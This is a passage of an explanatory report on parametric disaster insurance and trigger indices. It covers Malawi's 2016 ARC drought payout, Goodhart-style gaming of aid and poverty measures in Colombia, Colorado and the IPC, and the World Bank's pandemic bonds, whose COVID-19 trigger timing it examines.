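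- **Corrected result:** 2 million people at $42 each comes to about $84 million, which is nearly $26 million above the threshold.
- **Payout:** Reeves worked out from ARC's data that the policy covered about 27% of the cost above the threshold. That gives about $7 million.

The actual payout of $8.1 million implies a modelled cost of about $88.6 million, which corresponds to 2.1 million people. That rounds to the reported "2 million".

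The payout was very sensitive to the modelled number of people affected. An estimate of about 1.74 million would have produced $4 million, and raising that estimate by a fifth doubled the payout. A small change in the assumed share of fast-ripening maize could therefore have changed the payout by millions of dollars.

The $8.1 million payout was about 2% of the $395 million response plan that the government drew up with the UN and aid groups. Even a perfect index would not have closed the gap, because the payout would have reached its maximum at about 4 million people, and that maximum was $30 million, less than 8% of the plan. The faulty index may have cost Malawi up to $22 million, but at least $365 million of the need was never insured.

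### From emergency to payment

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | The president declares an emergency, and the working group rejects the model's result |
| May 2016 | The official assessment finds 6.5 million people in need |
| July 2016 | The government estimates the response at $395 million, with $304 million still to find |
| August–September 2016 | The university researcher surveys farmers across the country |
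| 14 November 2016 | ARC announces a payout of about $8.1 million |
| January 2017 | Malawi receives the money |
| March 2017 | The treasury moves it to an account from which officials can spend it |

Malawi's plan had assumed a payout in May 2016, so that food distribution could start by August. When the money finally came, officials and aid groups used it to fill gaps in a relief effort already under way. They assigned $2.4 million to cash transfers, $2.6 million to beans and other pulses, and $3.1 million to restocking the national grain reserve. ARC's promise of a payout helped somewhat before the money arrived, because the World Food Programme borrowed to expand cash transfers on the understanding that the payout would cover the loan.

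Malawi's payout exceeded its premium by $3.4 million. Reeves argues that the country still made a loss, because ARC itself values early aid at four times as much as late aid. Malawi would have lost overall if a dollar in April 2016 was worth more than about $1.70 the following January. That is plausible for a country short of food, but the fourfold figure comes from ARC's case for its own insurance, not from a study of this drought.

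ARC's system had worked much better in Mauritania. After a poor season in 2014, it paid the country $6.3 million in January 2015, and families received food from April, before the lean season. Niger also received a payout that year, but the money was held up in the national treasury, and food distribution had not begun six months later. An accurate index would have prevented most of Malawi's delay, but the money might still have been held in its treasury for two months.

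### Who could reopen the result?

Reeves saw Malawi's lack of an agreed way to challenge the model as one of the main defects. ARC confirmed to ActionAid that it had no set process for reviewing a payout decision. e-Pact adds that ARC compared the model with conditions on the ground after each season, but not before deciding whether to pay. ARC also lacked a plain-English policy on basis risk.

Reeves calls Africa RiskView a "black box", too complex for most of the people it affected to question. African Risk Capacity (ARC) replied that the model was the most transparent in use for this type of insurance, that governments receive the software and training, and that each country leads its own customisation every year. Outside experts told e-Pact that they could not test the model independently because the software was not public. ARC answered that its methods, formulas and data were available.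 But more openness about the formulas might not have helped much in Malawi, because the main error ARC identified was about which seed farmers had planted, and a farmer could have corrected that without seeing the software.

Accounts also differ on how ARC came to pay. A senior Malawian official told ActionAid that ARC's staff had refused a review and that the government had to take its case to the board. ActionAid also heard that the World Bank had pressed ARC to pay, to protect the reputation of climate insurance. In September a Malawian newspaper reported the finance minister as saying that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, half the final sum. ARC denied negotiating. The $4 million report is consistent with bargaining, but also with an unfinished model run, because the payout depended so strongly on the assumptions, and the public evidence does not show which it was.

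ARC also insisted that the money was not an ex gratia payment, one made without any duty to pay, because the corrected index had crossed the threshold. The sum did come from a formula, but the formula belonged to an amended policy, which the insurance company's members approved after the season was over. Under the policy Malawi had originally bought, the model gave no payout, so the payment depended on the decision to amend that policy, which was a matter of judgment.

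The German government was another of ARC's main funders. Reeves reports that Frank Fass-Metz, of Germany's development ministry, was adamant at a climate conference in Marrakech on 8 November 2016 that the case must not set a precedent for negotiating payouts after the agreed conditions had not been met. Germany's development bank, KfW, was still among the members that approved the change, and ARC says the vote was unanimous.

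The concern was reasonable, because a government will ask for a review when the payout is too low but has no reason to ask when it is too high. If insurers correct errors only in the customer's favour, they have to charge everyone more. ARC had also passed more than half of its drought risk for that season to commercial reinsurers, which need to know what they are covering. Reopening results under political pressure also removes much of the certainty that makes a trigger useful.

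But refusing to reopen this case would have been hard to defend. ARC had found a factual error that changed the result from nothing to $8.1 million, and millions of people in the insured country were hungry. However, nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence would justify a correction or who would judge it. An audit rule, which gives affected people the right to demand a ground check, is one way to settle this in the contract.

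### Malawi after 2016

Malawi did not buy a policy for the following season. None of the key officials and experts ActionAid interviewed would have renewed it, and the government had to set its next budget before it knew whether ARC would pay. Forecasts of good rain gave it another reason to save the premium. ARC said it would do more to check the information countries supply, and its technical staff began looking at how to include temperature and the timing of dry spells. DFID, then the UK's aid department, accepted e-Pact's recommendations and said it was working with ARC to address them.

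Malawi later returned, and its policies have paid out after two severe droughts. The World Economic Forum's *Can parametric insurance mitigate Africa's climate risk?* (2022) confirms that the first payout, of $14.2 million, was for the 2021–22 season. According to Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC*, that was the country's driest season since 1981, and ARC planned to pay in June 2022. By then Malawi had separate cover for different regions, so good rain in one would not necessarily hide drought in another. Officials told ActionAid that they had wanted this in 2015. ARC said the idea had come up but was not thoroughly discussed.

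The second payout followed the El Niño drought of 2023–24. The government declared a state of disaster in March 2024, and on 2 August it received a cheque for $11.2 million, according to AllAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group Issue $11.2 Million* (2024). The plan was to give food to about 235,000 households and cash to 118,000. Some reports put the total at $11.6 million because they include $400,000 that the UN refugee agency received under a separate policy for refugees in Malawi, according to Africa Science News' *UNHCR provides critical assistance to Malawi nationals and refugees amid crippling drought*.

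The wait from declaration to payment was a little over four months, about half as long as in 2016–17. The index had correctly detected two disasters in a row, but both were extreme droughts, which are the easiest for a rainfall index to detect. A harder test would be another season like 2015–16, when heavy rain arrived too late to save the crop.

ARC has also tried paying without waiting for the harvest. The Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme's *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance* describes a pilot in Malawi and Zambia that pays when rainfall is low early in the season. In 2024–25 the pilot paid $311,000 for Malawi, where drought could affect up to 9 million people, according to Africa RiskView.

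## Do measures get worse once money depends on them?

Malawi's index failed in 2015–16 because officials and modellers had made a wrong assumption about maize, not because anyone tried to cheat. The index would have been just as wrong if no payout had depended on it. Critics of numerical targets have a different concern. They argue that an index that works well while people only study it can get worse once they stand to gain or lose money by it.

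Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once officials start using it to control something. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. They were thinking partly of AI systems, but all four apply to aid. In aid, a Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between an index and human need once decisions depend on the index.

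### The four variants

The *regressional* variant comes from ordinary error. An agency that picks the districts with the highest readings will pick some that are very needy and some whose readings are far too high by chance. On average, the chosen districts are less needy than their readings suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone.

In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that held in ordinary conditions breaks down in extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. A cyclone trigger that relied on such gauges would underestimate the storms it was meant to detect. Drought indices have a similar weakness if analysts fit them to mild droughts, when families can still sell animals to buy food. After three bad years the animals are gone, and the same shortage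 of rain does more harm.

In the *causal* variant, whoever uses the index intervenes in a way that changes how it relates to need. Suppose a government tracks hunger through maize prices in town markets and then sells cheap grain in those towns. Prices fall and the index improves, but families in remote villages are as hungry as before. Malawi's government accidentally did something similar when it promoted fast-ripening maize while its drought model was still based on the slower kind.

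The *adversarial* variant involves people with other goals, such as a family that hides a television from an interviewer or an official who edits a score. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, which holds that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it. They also retell the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding the snakes. An agency that pays a fixed sum per household could see a milder version of this if families split in two on paper.

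### The regressional case in numbers

Suppose that index = need + noise, where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with need. Reliability is the share of the variation in the index that comes from real differences in need. Then:

expected need = mean + reliability × (index − mean)

If district scores have a mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.6, a district that scores 70 has an expected need of 50 + 0.6 × 20, or 62, and the other 8 points are, on average, measurement error.

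The formula is the best straight-line prediction of need from the index. The slope of that line is the covariance of need and index divided by the variance of the index. Since the noise is unrelated to need, the covariance equals the variance of need. If need has a variance of 60 and the noise a variance of 40, the slope is 60/100, or 0.6. If both also follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The district's true need then has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between 57 and 67.

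If every district's data are equally reliable, the correction leaves their ranking unchanged, so an agency that funds the top ten will fund the same ten. If reliability varies, the ranking can change. A district with a reading of 66 and a reliability of 0.9 has an expected need of 64.4, so it is probably worse off than the district with a reading of 70.

An agency can misjudge its own results for the same reason. If it measured the 70-point district again, with new random error, it should expect a reading of 62 even if it had sent no aid. If it had sent aid, it could easily credit the aid with the 8-point drop.

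*Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's law isn't about this kind of error, which was there all along. The objection is fair, since most basis risk exists before any money is at stake, and calling it a Goodhart effect makes gaming look more common than it is. But the formula still matters for triggers, because the error is largest at the extreme readings, and those are the only ones a trigger-based agency acts on.

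The correction also depends on the kind of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise does only mild damage. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme need, the highest readings can correspond to *lower* need.

Suppose 1,000 districts have the mean and variances above, and typing errors give ten of them readings between 80 and 100 regardless of their true need. Without these errors, only one or two districts would read above 80, so nearly all the readings above 80 are mistakes. Expected need rises with the index for most of the range, then drops back close to the average of 50 at the top. An agency that funded the districts with the highest readings first would mostly be sending money to districts whose readings were mistyped.

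### Colombia's poverty score

Some of the best evidence of manipulation comes from a poverty score, which resembles a disaster trigger in that a benefit depends on which side of a threshold an index falls. In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using their answers to questions about housing, utilities, education and family members. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, while municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

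Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied interview records from 1994 to 2003 covering about 18 million people in urban areas. Without manipulation, the number of families should change gradually from one score to the next. But once municipal officials learned the scoring formula, some time after July 1997, a sharp break appeared at the eligibility limit of 47, with many more families just inside the limit than just outside it.

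Camacho and Conover then looked for signs of how people had cheated. In some municipalities, an unusually high share of the families interviewed in a given month had almost identical answers. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and interviewers had visited 91% of them after 1997. In most records the score matched the answers, so most of the cheating did not involve entering a false total. But a few municipalities recorded clusters of zeros that the families' answers could not have produced.

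Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the change in scores. To check whether a recession had made more families poor, they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained from a low score, and found no break at 47. They also checked whether officials had become better at finding poor families, but the numbers of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady.

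The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, and Camacho and Conover kept this result in the version published in 2011. It suggests that local politicians did much of the cheating to win votes, although there were also stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children. Politicians adapted to whichever part of the system voters cared about. Before the formula was known, many people thought an interview alone would qualify them, and many politicians held more interviews around election time.

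*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), citing the published study, puts the scale of the problem at the equivalent of 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget. A break at the threshold can't reveal all of the cheating, because an official who changed a family's score from 60 to 30 would have left no pile-up at 47.

### What families tell interviewers

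Families can also change their own answers. Björkegren and colleagues describe a study in Indonesia in which researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a later survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem less wealthy.

Hunger is harder for an interviewer to check than ownership of a television, which is sometimes visible. Tadesse, Abate and Zewdie (2020), in *Biases in self-reported food insecurity measurement*, tested answers to four common survey questions about food shortage. They worked in two districts of northern Ethiopia where households are chronically short of food and several aid projects have operated.

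They used a list experiment, which lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. In an invented example, half the households hear three harmless statements and report only how many are true for them. The other half hear the same three plus "someone here went a whole day without eating". If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 1.9, the difference of 0.3 implies that someone went without food in about 30% of households. Researchers then ask the question directly. If 45% say yes, people are exaggerating hunger, and if only 20% do, they are hiding it.

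The Ethiopian team found significant bias when interviewers asked directly, but that doesn't prove people were gaming the survey. The team was concerned with both economic motives and social desirability. A family may exaggerate hunger to get aid or deny it out of shame. The method also gives only a group average, so an agency could use it to correct a district's figure but not to identify which families misreported.

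### Blocked rain gauges in Colorado

Index insurance is meant to avoid these problems by basing payments on something farmers can't control, such as rainfall, instead of on losses, which they can exaggerate. But farmers can still interfere with the measurement. Two farmers in south-eastern Colorado had federal crop insurance that paid when less rain or snow fell than usual. They tampered with gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to stop them from recording rain, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*.

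They covered gauges with farm equipment (a disc blade, in one case), filled them with silicone, cut wires, and tipped over the buckets that collected the rain. Some of the gauges belonged to the national weather agency. Both men pleaded guilty. The courts sentenced one to two months in prison and the other to six, and ordered $3.1 million in restitution. The men agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims. The estate of a whistleblower who had brought a civil case against them was to receive about $500,000.

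Blocking a rain gauge to raise a payout is a clear example of the adversarial variant. It takes almost no effort, and it can affect a large payment because one gauge may represent the rain over a wide area. A false reading could also raise payouts to neighbours who had done nothing wrong. Insurers can make such fraud harder by comparing each gauge with those nearby, though that works less well where gauges are far apart, as in much of rural Africa.

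### A pile-up on the unexpected side

People can also distort an index at a threshold without trying to get the money. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is the global standard for judging the severity of food crises, and it guides about $6 billion of aid a year. In each country, a working group of analysts from the UN, aid groups and national institutions reviews surveys and other evidence. The group then agrees in private on the share of people in each area who are in "crisis" or worse. If that share is at least 20%, the whole area counts as in crisis, which signals an urgent need for help.

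Many donors suspect the groups of inflating their figures. This was a common concern among the more than 20 aid officials and analysts interviewed for *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, a 2025 *Nature Food* study. If the figures were inflated, results should pile up at or just above 20%. The researchers rounded the results of 9,394 area assessments made between 2017 and 2023 to the nearest 5% and compared them with a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the distribution.

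| Share of people in crisis or worse | Assessments compared with the smooth curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The results clustered just *below* the threshold. In Colombia, a family gained by falling below the threshold, but here an area that does so loses its claim to urgent help, so the clustering is hard to explain as an attempt to get funding.

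The researchers also compared 1,849 assessments with the household surveys behind them. A plain average of the survey indicators put 293.1 million people in crisis or worse, while the working groups had counted 226.9 million. On that basis, the groups missed more than one in five of these people, and leaving out any single indicator did not change the overall result. But a plain average is not a true count either, and a group may have good reasons to trust one indicator over another. Using the worst indicator in each area instead gave a total of 488.2 million, so the size of the undercount depends heavily on the comparison.

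The researchers roughly calculate that only about 6.5% of the people missing from the count were in areas near the 20% line. The threshold does seem to distort the figures, but most of the undercount has some other cause. The most likely cause is caution, since the groups undercounted more when their indicators disagreed. Analysts who know that donors suspect exaggeration may choose the lower figure to avoid being accused of it. Nobody outside the meetings can confirm this, and in Afghanistan the groups may also have allowed for food aid that was already on its way.

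Agencies use these figures to trigger emergency funding, co-author Kathy Baylis explains in a UC Santa Barbara news release. The research team thinks machine learning could support the working groups but should not replace them, according to the University of Illinois College of ACES. A fixed formula would prevent analysts from nudging a result to 15%. But it would also give families and local officials more reason to distort the survey answers, because nobody would be there to discount implausible ones.

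An index can also become inaccurate because fewer people are collecting the data. The estimated number of acutely hungry people fell from 343 million in 2024 to 318 million in 2025. ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025* attributes this mainly to data from fewer countries, not to a real improvement. The World Bank, in *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark*, estimates that a third of people in crisis-affected areas were outside official monitoring that year. Under a trigger based on the global total, the missing data would have counted as a fall in hunger.

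### Designing a rule that expects manipulation

Lenders and other companies that score people often keep the formula secret and refit it from time to time, but secrecy is weak protection. In 2015 Bloomberg described a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) retell that story and test another approach: measuring how easily people can change each behaviour and allowing for it in advance.

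Their model assumes that each further change in behaviour takes more effort than the last. If changing a behaviour by *d* units takes effort worth ½*cd*² shillings, and the rule pays *w* shillings for each unit, a person gains most by changing it by *w*/*c*. For example, if a rule pays 6 shillings per text message and *c* is 0.5, people will send 12 extra texts. If everyone did this, the lender could subtract 12 from every count and lose nothing. The measure gets worse because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others, so the lender can't tell someone who naturally sends many texts from someone who is good at gaming the rule.

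To test the idea, the team put an app on the phones of 1,557 adults in Nairobi. The app at first only recorded their phone use, then paid them for changing one randomly chosen behaviour at a time. The number of texts they sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during working hours. In the last stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app classified them as having a certain trait, such as a high income. The team randomly assigned each person either a standard classification rule or one adjusted for manipulation, and showed only some of them its formula.

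For income, the adjusted rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three-quarters and the weight on incoming texts to zero, but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls. The table gives the typical error across all traits, meaning the gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them.

| Situation | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
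| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The adjusted rule is about 2% less accurate when nobody has a reason to manipulate (top row), but 11% more accurate when people know the formula. As a rough guide, it is worth using if there is more than about a 13% chance that people will learn the formula and act on it. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the adjusted rule raised it by only 9.3%. An agency that wants to explain its decisions to the people they affect could therefore lose much less accuracy by using the adjusted rule.

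The protection is only partial, though, and "Manipulation-Proof" in the paper's 2020 title had become "Manipulation-Robust" by 2025. People also did far less damage to the standard rule than the model predicted. Its error was $4.64, not the predicted $7.78, so the adjusted rule's real advantage was about a seventh of the predicted one. The phone data were already weak, explaining less than 3% of the variation in people's incomes.

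The experiment helps to test the habit of refitting a rule to new data. In one of the team's simulations, the standard rule put most of its weight on a behaviour that was easy to fake. People faked it, so the refitted rule dropped that behaviour, people stopped faking it, and the next version relied on it again. Each version looked accurate on the latest data but failed in use. The simulation was chosen to show this danger, and in other cases repeated refitting settles on a stable rule. But if an agency revises an index after every bad season, a good fit to last season's data does not prove that it has fixed the problem.

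Aid agencies already make a cruder version of the same trade-off when they base a trigger on rainfall instead of asking families whether they are hungry. Rainfall is much harder to manipulate, but it is a less direct measure of hunger, so the loss in accuracy is probably well above 2%.

### Can anyone game a satellite?

Satellites largely prevent tampering with the raw data. Nobody in Chad can make a satellite record less rain, whereas a government that wanted to exaggerate a drought could block a rain gauge. But some providers correct their satellite estimates using gauges on the ground, so a false gauge reading could still have a small effect.

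But people also have to choose an index's dataset, months, crop and threshold, and which years count as normal. In an invented example, a satellite has measured 340 mm of rain this season, and the trigger pays if rainfall is below 80% of the median for earlier years. The previous ten seasons, from oldest to newest, had 520, 480, 500, 540, 460, 380, 350, 400, 360 and 390 mm.

| Years that count as normal | Median | This season | Result |
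|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 380 mm | 89% of normal | No payout |
| Last 10 | 430 mm | 79% of normal | Payout |

Either reference period is defensible, since a recent one fits a changing climate better and a longer one is less affected by a run of dry years. Someone who wanted to avoid paying could therefore choose five years and give a respectable reason. Three datasets, two reference periods, two crop lengths and two ways to set the planting date would give the designers 24 versions of the index, and whoever made the final choice could first check what each version would have paid.

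Customisation is open to influence in the same way. Malawi's crop setting, apparently an honest mistake, made the difference between no payout and $8.1 million. Someone with an interest in the result could have chosen the same setting on purpose, and the records might look no different. Critics of the World Bank's pandemic bonds likewise objected mostly to the payout criteria, not to false data.

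Designers need to look at past payouts to check whether the index works, but they could publish what every reasonable version would have paid and explain why they chose theirs. There is little room for influence if most versions agree. If they disagree as sharply as the two in the table, outsiders will at least know that the choice of reference period decided the result.

### How much of the failure is gaming?

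There seems to be no count of index failures by cause, so any overall percentage would be a guess. The answer also depends on the kind of index. In the drought and hunger indices covered so far, most of the documented failure comes from honest error or caution. Malawi's indices missed droughts without anyone cheating. The Colorado fraud was serious, but it involved only a few gauges and a few million dollars. The hunger estimates are clearly distorted at the threshold, but about 93% of the estimated undercount lies away from it.

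Gaming is a much larger part of the problem where families or local officials supply the data, as in Colombia. Even there, a score can do harm when nobody games it. Kenya's government now uses machine learning to predict people's incomes from dozens of questions about how they live and what they own, and bases their charges for health cover on those predictions. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) found that the system had shifted costs onto the poorest. The charges give families a reason to hide possessions, but the documented harm comes from the model's predictions.

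These comparisons probably understate gaming, because honest errors are easier to discover. When an index misses a drought, the error is visible in hungry people and ruined crops, but after successful gaming the money arrives and the data look normal. Camacho and Conover could detect cheating because they had millions of scores and a threshold to check them against. A national drought trigger produces only a few readings a year, far too few to reveal a suspicious cluster near the threshold. Checking whether its designers favoured one side would require examining the choices they made before the first reading.

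## Who writes the trigger, and whose interests does it serve?

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility shows how much can depend on the way a trigger is written. The Bank set it up in 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people while donors were slow to respond. The facility held insurance cover from July 2017 to July 2020, a period that included an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo and then COVID-19.

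In a 2017 speech, Jim Yong Kim, a doctor who was then president of the World Bank, promised that when Ebola came back, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash" to stop it (Alloway 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*). But under the contract that investors in the Bank's pandemic bonds signed that year, they would lose no money until Ebola had killed 250 people.

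### How the bonds and swaps worked

In July 2017, investors bought $320 million of bonds that worked like Mexico's catastrophe bonds. If an outbreak met the criteria within three years, the investors would lose some or all of their money, and the facility would pass it on as grants to the poorest countries. In return, the Bank paid them interest well above Libor, the benchmark rate at the time. Insurance companies provided another $105 million of cover through swaps, collecting a yearly premium and promising to pay if an outbreak met the same criteria.

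The cover came in two classes. The figures below are from the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) and Artemis' directory entry on the deal, *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | New influenza viruses, coronaviruses | Ebola and its relatives, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Bonds and swaps | $275 million | $150 million |
| Bond interest above Libor | 6.9% | 11.5% |
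| Modelled chance of any payout | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled average loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Most it could pay for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |

Donors paid the premiums, so the countries covered paid nothing. If the modelled figures are yearly, as is usual for such bonds, the average payout would be about $21 million a year (3.57% of $275 million plus 7.74% of $150 million). The premiums came to about $36 million a year, so donors would have been paying roughly $1.70 for each dollar they could expect the facility to receive. The difference was the investors' reward for taking the risk.

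### Who drafted the criteria

According to *Health as a "global public good"* (Stein and Sridhar, 2017), a working group developed most of the payout method and the risk models. Its members were the World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO), the reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re, and AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling firm in Boston. The two reinsurers also helped to sell the bonds and took on the swaps, so they helped to write the conditions under which they would have to pay. AIR was later responsible for deciding whether an outbreak met the criteria, and the details of its model were proprietary.

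No government that stood to receive the money was in the working group. The facility's steering body did include two such governments (Haiti and Liberia in 2020), but only the donors Australia, Germany and Japan could vote.

The thresholds depend partly on the diseases and partly on the "affordability and risk appetite of investors and reinsurers", according to a Bank document quoted by Stein and Sridhar. These two considerations conflict. An epidemic is cheapest to stop when it is small. WHO estimated that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. But many small outbreaks die out, and an insurer that paid at the first cases would pay often. If an early trigger released the whole $150 million of Class B every third year, payouts would average $50 million a year, and the premium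 would have to be even higher. Donors would do better to keep that money in a bank account. Insurance makes sense for rare losses, so an insurer has to wait until an outbreak is clearly one of the rare ones that don't die out early.

Investors also needed an event they could price from past data and that nobody could dispute afterwards. One fund manager told Alloway that investors were used to property claims and had never looked at how WHO responds to outbreaks. Reported case counts are volatile in the first weeks, which gives investors another reason to prefer a late trigger.

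Strict criteria suited the Bank and its donors too. With a fixed premium budget, a rarer trigger buys more cover, and the World Bank (2017) launched the facility as worth more than $500 million. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, doubts that investors asked for the most complicated criterion, a test of how fast cases were growing. The test made the bonds harder to understand, which gave investors an excuse to charge more, but it also made a payout less likely, which should have lowered the premium. The drafting was private, so outsiders can only guess who wanted the test.

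### The criteria for a payout

The prospectus ran to 386 pages. For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- **Waiting period:** at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak.
- **Size:** at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank. Class A required more than 2,500 deaths, according to Artemis.
- **Spread:** at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries.
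- **Confirmation:** confirmed cases had to make up more than 20% of all reported cases.
- **Growth:** total cases in the borrowing countries had to be rising at an exponential rate, by AIR's calculation.

The borrowing countries include middle-income ones such as China, although only the poorest could receive the money. All the conditions had to be met at the same time.

### Ebola in the DRC

The DRC's tenth recorded Ebola outbreak lasted from 2018 to 2020 and killed almost 2,300 people. The bonds and swaps paid nothing, because Ebola also had to kill at least 20 people in a second country. On their own, the confirmed deaths were high enough for a payout of 30% of Class B ($45 million) by December 2018 and 60% ($90 million) by June 2019, when they had reached almost 1,400.

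The outbreak killed four people in Uganda after a family crossed the border to seek treatment, according to *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025). The real number may have been higher, since countries with weak health systems miss some deaths. Even with 20 deaths in Uganda, the outbreak would have had to pass the growth test, and a slow epidemic can kill many people without passing it.

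Madhav and colleagues argue that the trigger worked as its designers intended, because they built the facility for epidemics in several countries. In their view, critics should have questioned that aim rather than the numbers in the criteria. Madhav had worked on the subject at AIR and is not disinterested, but the distinction between the aim and the numbers is useful. The drafters had in mind the 2014 epidemic, which spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. A single-country epidemic with more than 2,000 deaths fell outside their definition, and a more accurate death count would not have changed that.

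The border condition also had a perverse effect. The better health workers in the DRC and Uganda did at stopping Ebola from spreading abroad, the less likely the DRC was to receive the money. According to Alloway, investors asked whether bodies carried across the border would count.

### The cash window, where people decided

The facility had a second, smaller fund called the cash window, which held only donors' money. It could pay for outbreaks in a single country or for unknown diseases. A government had to request the money, and the steering body then decided whether to grant it. The cash window paid $11.4 million for the DRC's ninth Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the tenth in 2019, all of it to WHO and UNICEF.

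The steering body could take into account that an epidemic was dangerous before it had crossed a border, and for the tenth outbreak it paid slightly more than the $45 million that the first tier of Class B would have released. But the DRC's government had to submit a response plan with its request, and the three donors could have refused. Their fund, which Stein and Sridhar put at $50–100 million, also could not have matched the insurance in a much larger epidemic.

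### COVID-19 and the date of the trigger

Published accounts give several dates for the COVID-19 trigger, and some seem to contradict each other. AIR ruled on 9 April 2020 that the outbreak had not met the criteria. Later that month, the facility's steering body announced that the outbreak had met all of them on 31 March, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*.

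Both statements were correct, because AIR could judge the growth rate only after the fact. It made a separate calculation for each week, using data from that week and the next, and reported three days after the second week ended. The 9 April report used data up to 6 April but, according to the rating agency DBRS Morningstar, showed only that the bonds had not triggered as of 23 March. The next report used data from 31 March to 13 April and showed that the growth condition was first met on 31 March. AIR dated that report 16 April, but some accounts give 17 April, the day the news came out.

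| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Official start of the outbreak under the contract |
| 27 February 2020 | Iran reports 26 deaths, so a second country has passed 20 |
| 11 March | WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic |
| 23 March | The 12-week wait ends |
| 31 March | The growth condition first holds, as AIR later finds |
| 9 April | AIR's first report: criteria not met |
| 16 April | AIR's second report: criteria met |
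| 24 April | The facility receives $63.34 million from the swaps |
| 15 May | The facility receives $132.51 million from the bonds |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached the recipient countries |

The World Bank, as trustee of the fund, reports the receipts on its *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* page. They total $195.84 million, the maximum payout for a coronavirus, which was all of Class B and a sixth of Class A.

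AIR's finding came 107 days after the official start. The 12-week wait took up most of that time, and the growth test added a little over three weeks. If the contract had required only the death counts and the spread to a second country, it could have paid out from around the beginning of March, about six weeks sooner.

People with money at stake could not tell what AIR would decide. Bondholders were divided in the days before the first ruling, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. After that ruling, DBRS Morningstar's *Growth Rate of Eligible Coronavirus Cases Is the Last Hurdle* predicted that the outbreak would pass the growth test by late May, but AIR found in its next report that it already had. The finance magazine Euromoney had to correct or update its explanation of the criteria several times in March.

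### Counting cases where few people are tested

The Bank defended the timing by pointing out that when the outbreak met the criteria, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total. Meenan replies that the spread of those cases across 59 countries was already a sign of a severe crisis. By 24 April, when the first money reached the facility, the count had risen to 35,195, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020).

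A low count may also mean that few people have been tested. Suppose new infections in a country double each week, from 400 to 800 to 1,600, but its only laboratory can confirm 300 cases a week. If the country reports only confirmed cases, it will report 300 every week, and the index will show no growth. The countries that most need help with an epidemic often have the fewest laboratories, so they are the least able to prove that an epidemic is under way. A trigger like this can also create a Goodhart effect, since a government just short of a threshold gains from reporting a few more cases.

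Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting by poorest countries* attributes the ruling of 9 April to this dependence, but it was probably only part of the cause. The growth test covered all the borrowing countries together, and China's count had levelled off after mid-February. Artemis and DBRS Morningstar both thought this held the growth rate down. China's deaths had helped satisfy the size condition, but its success in controlling the virus then seems to have delayed money for much poorer countries.

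### "Designed to fail" or badly executed?

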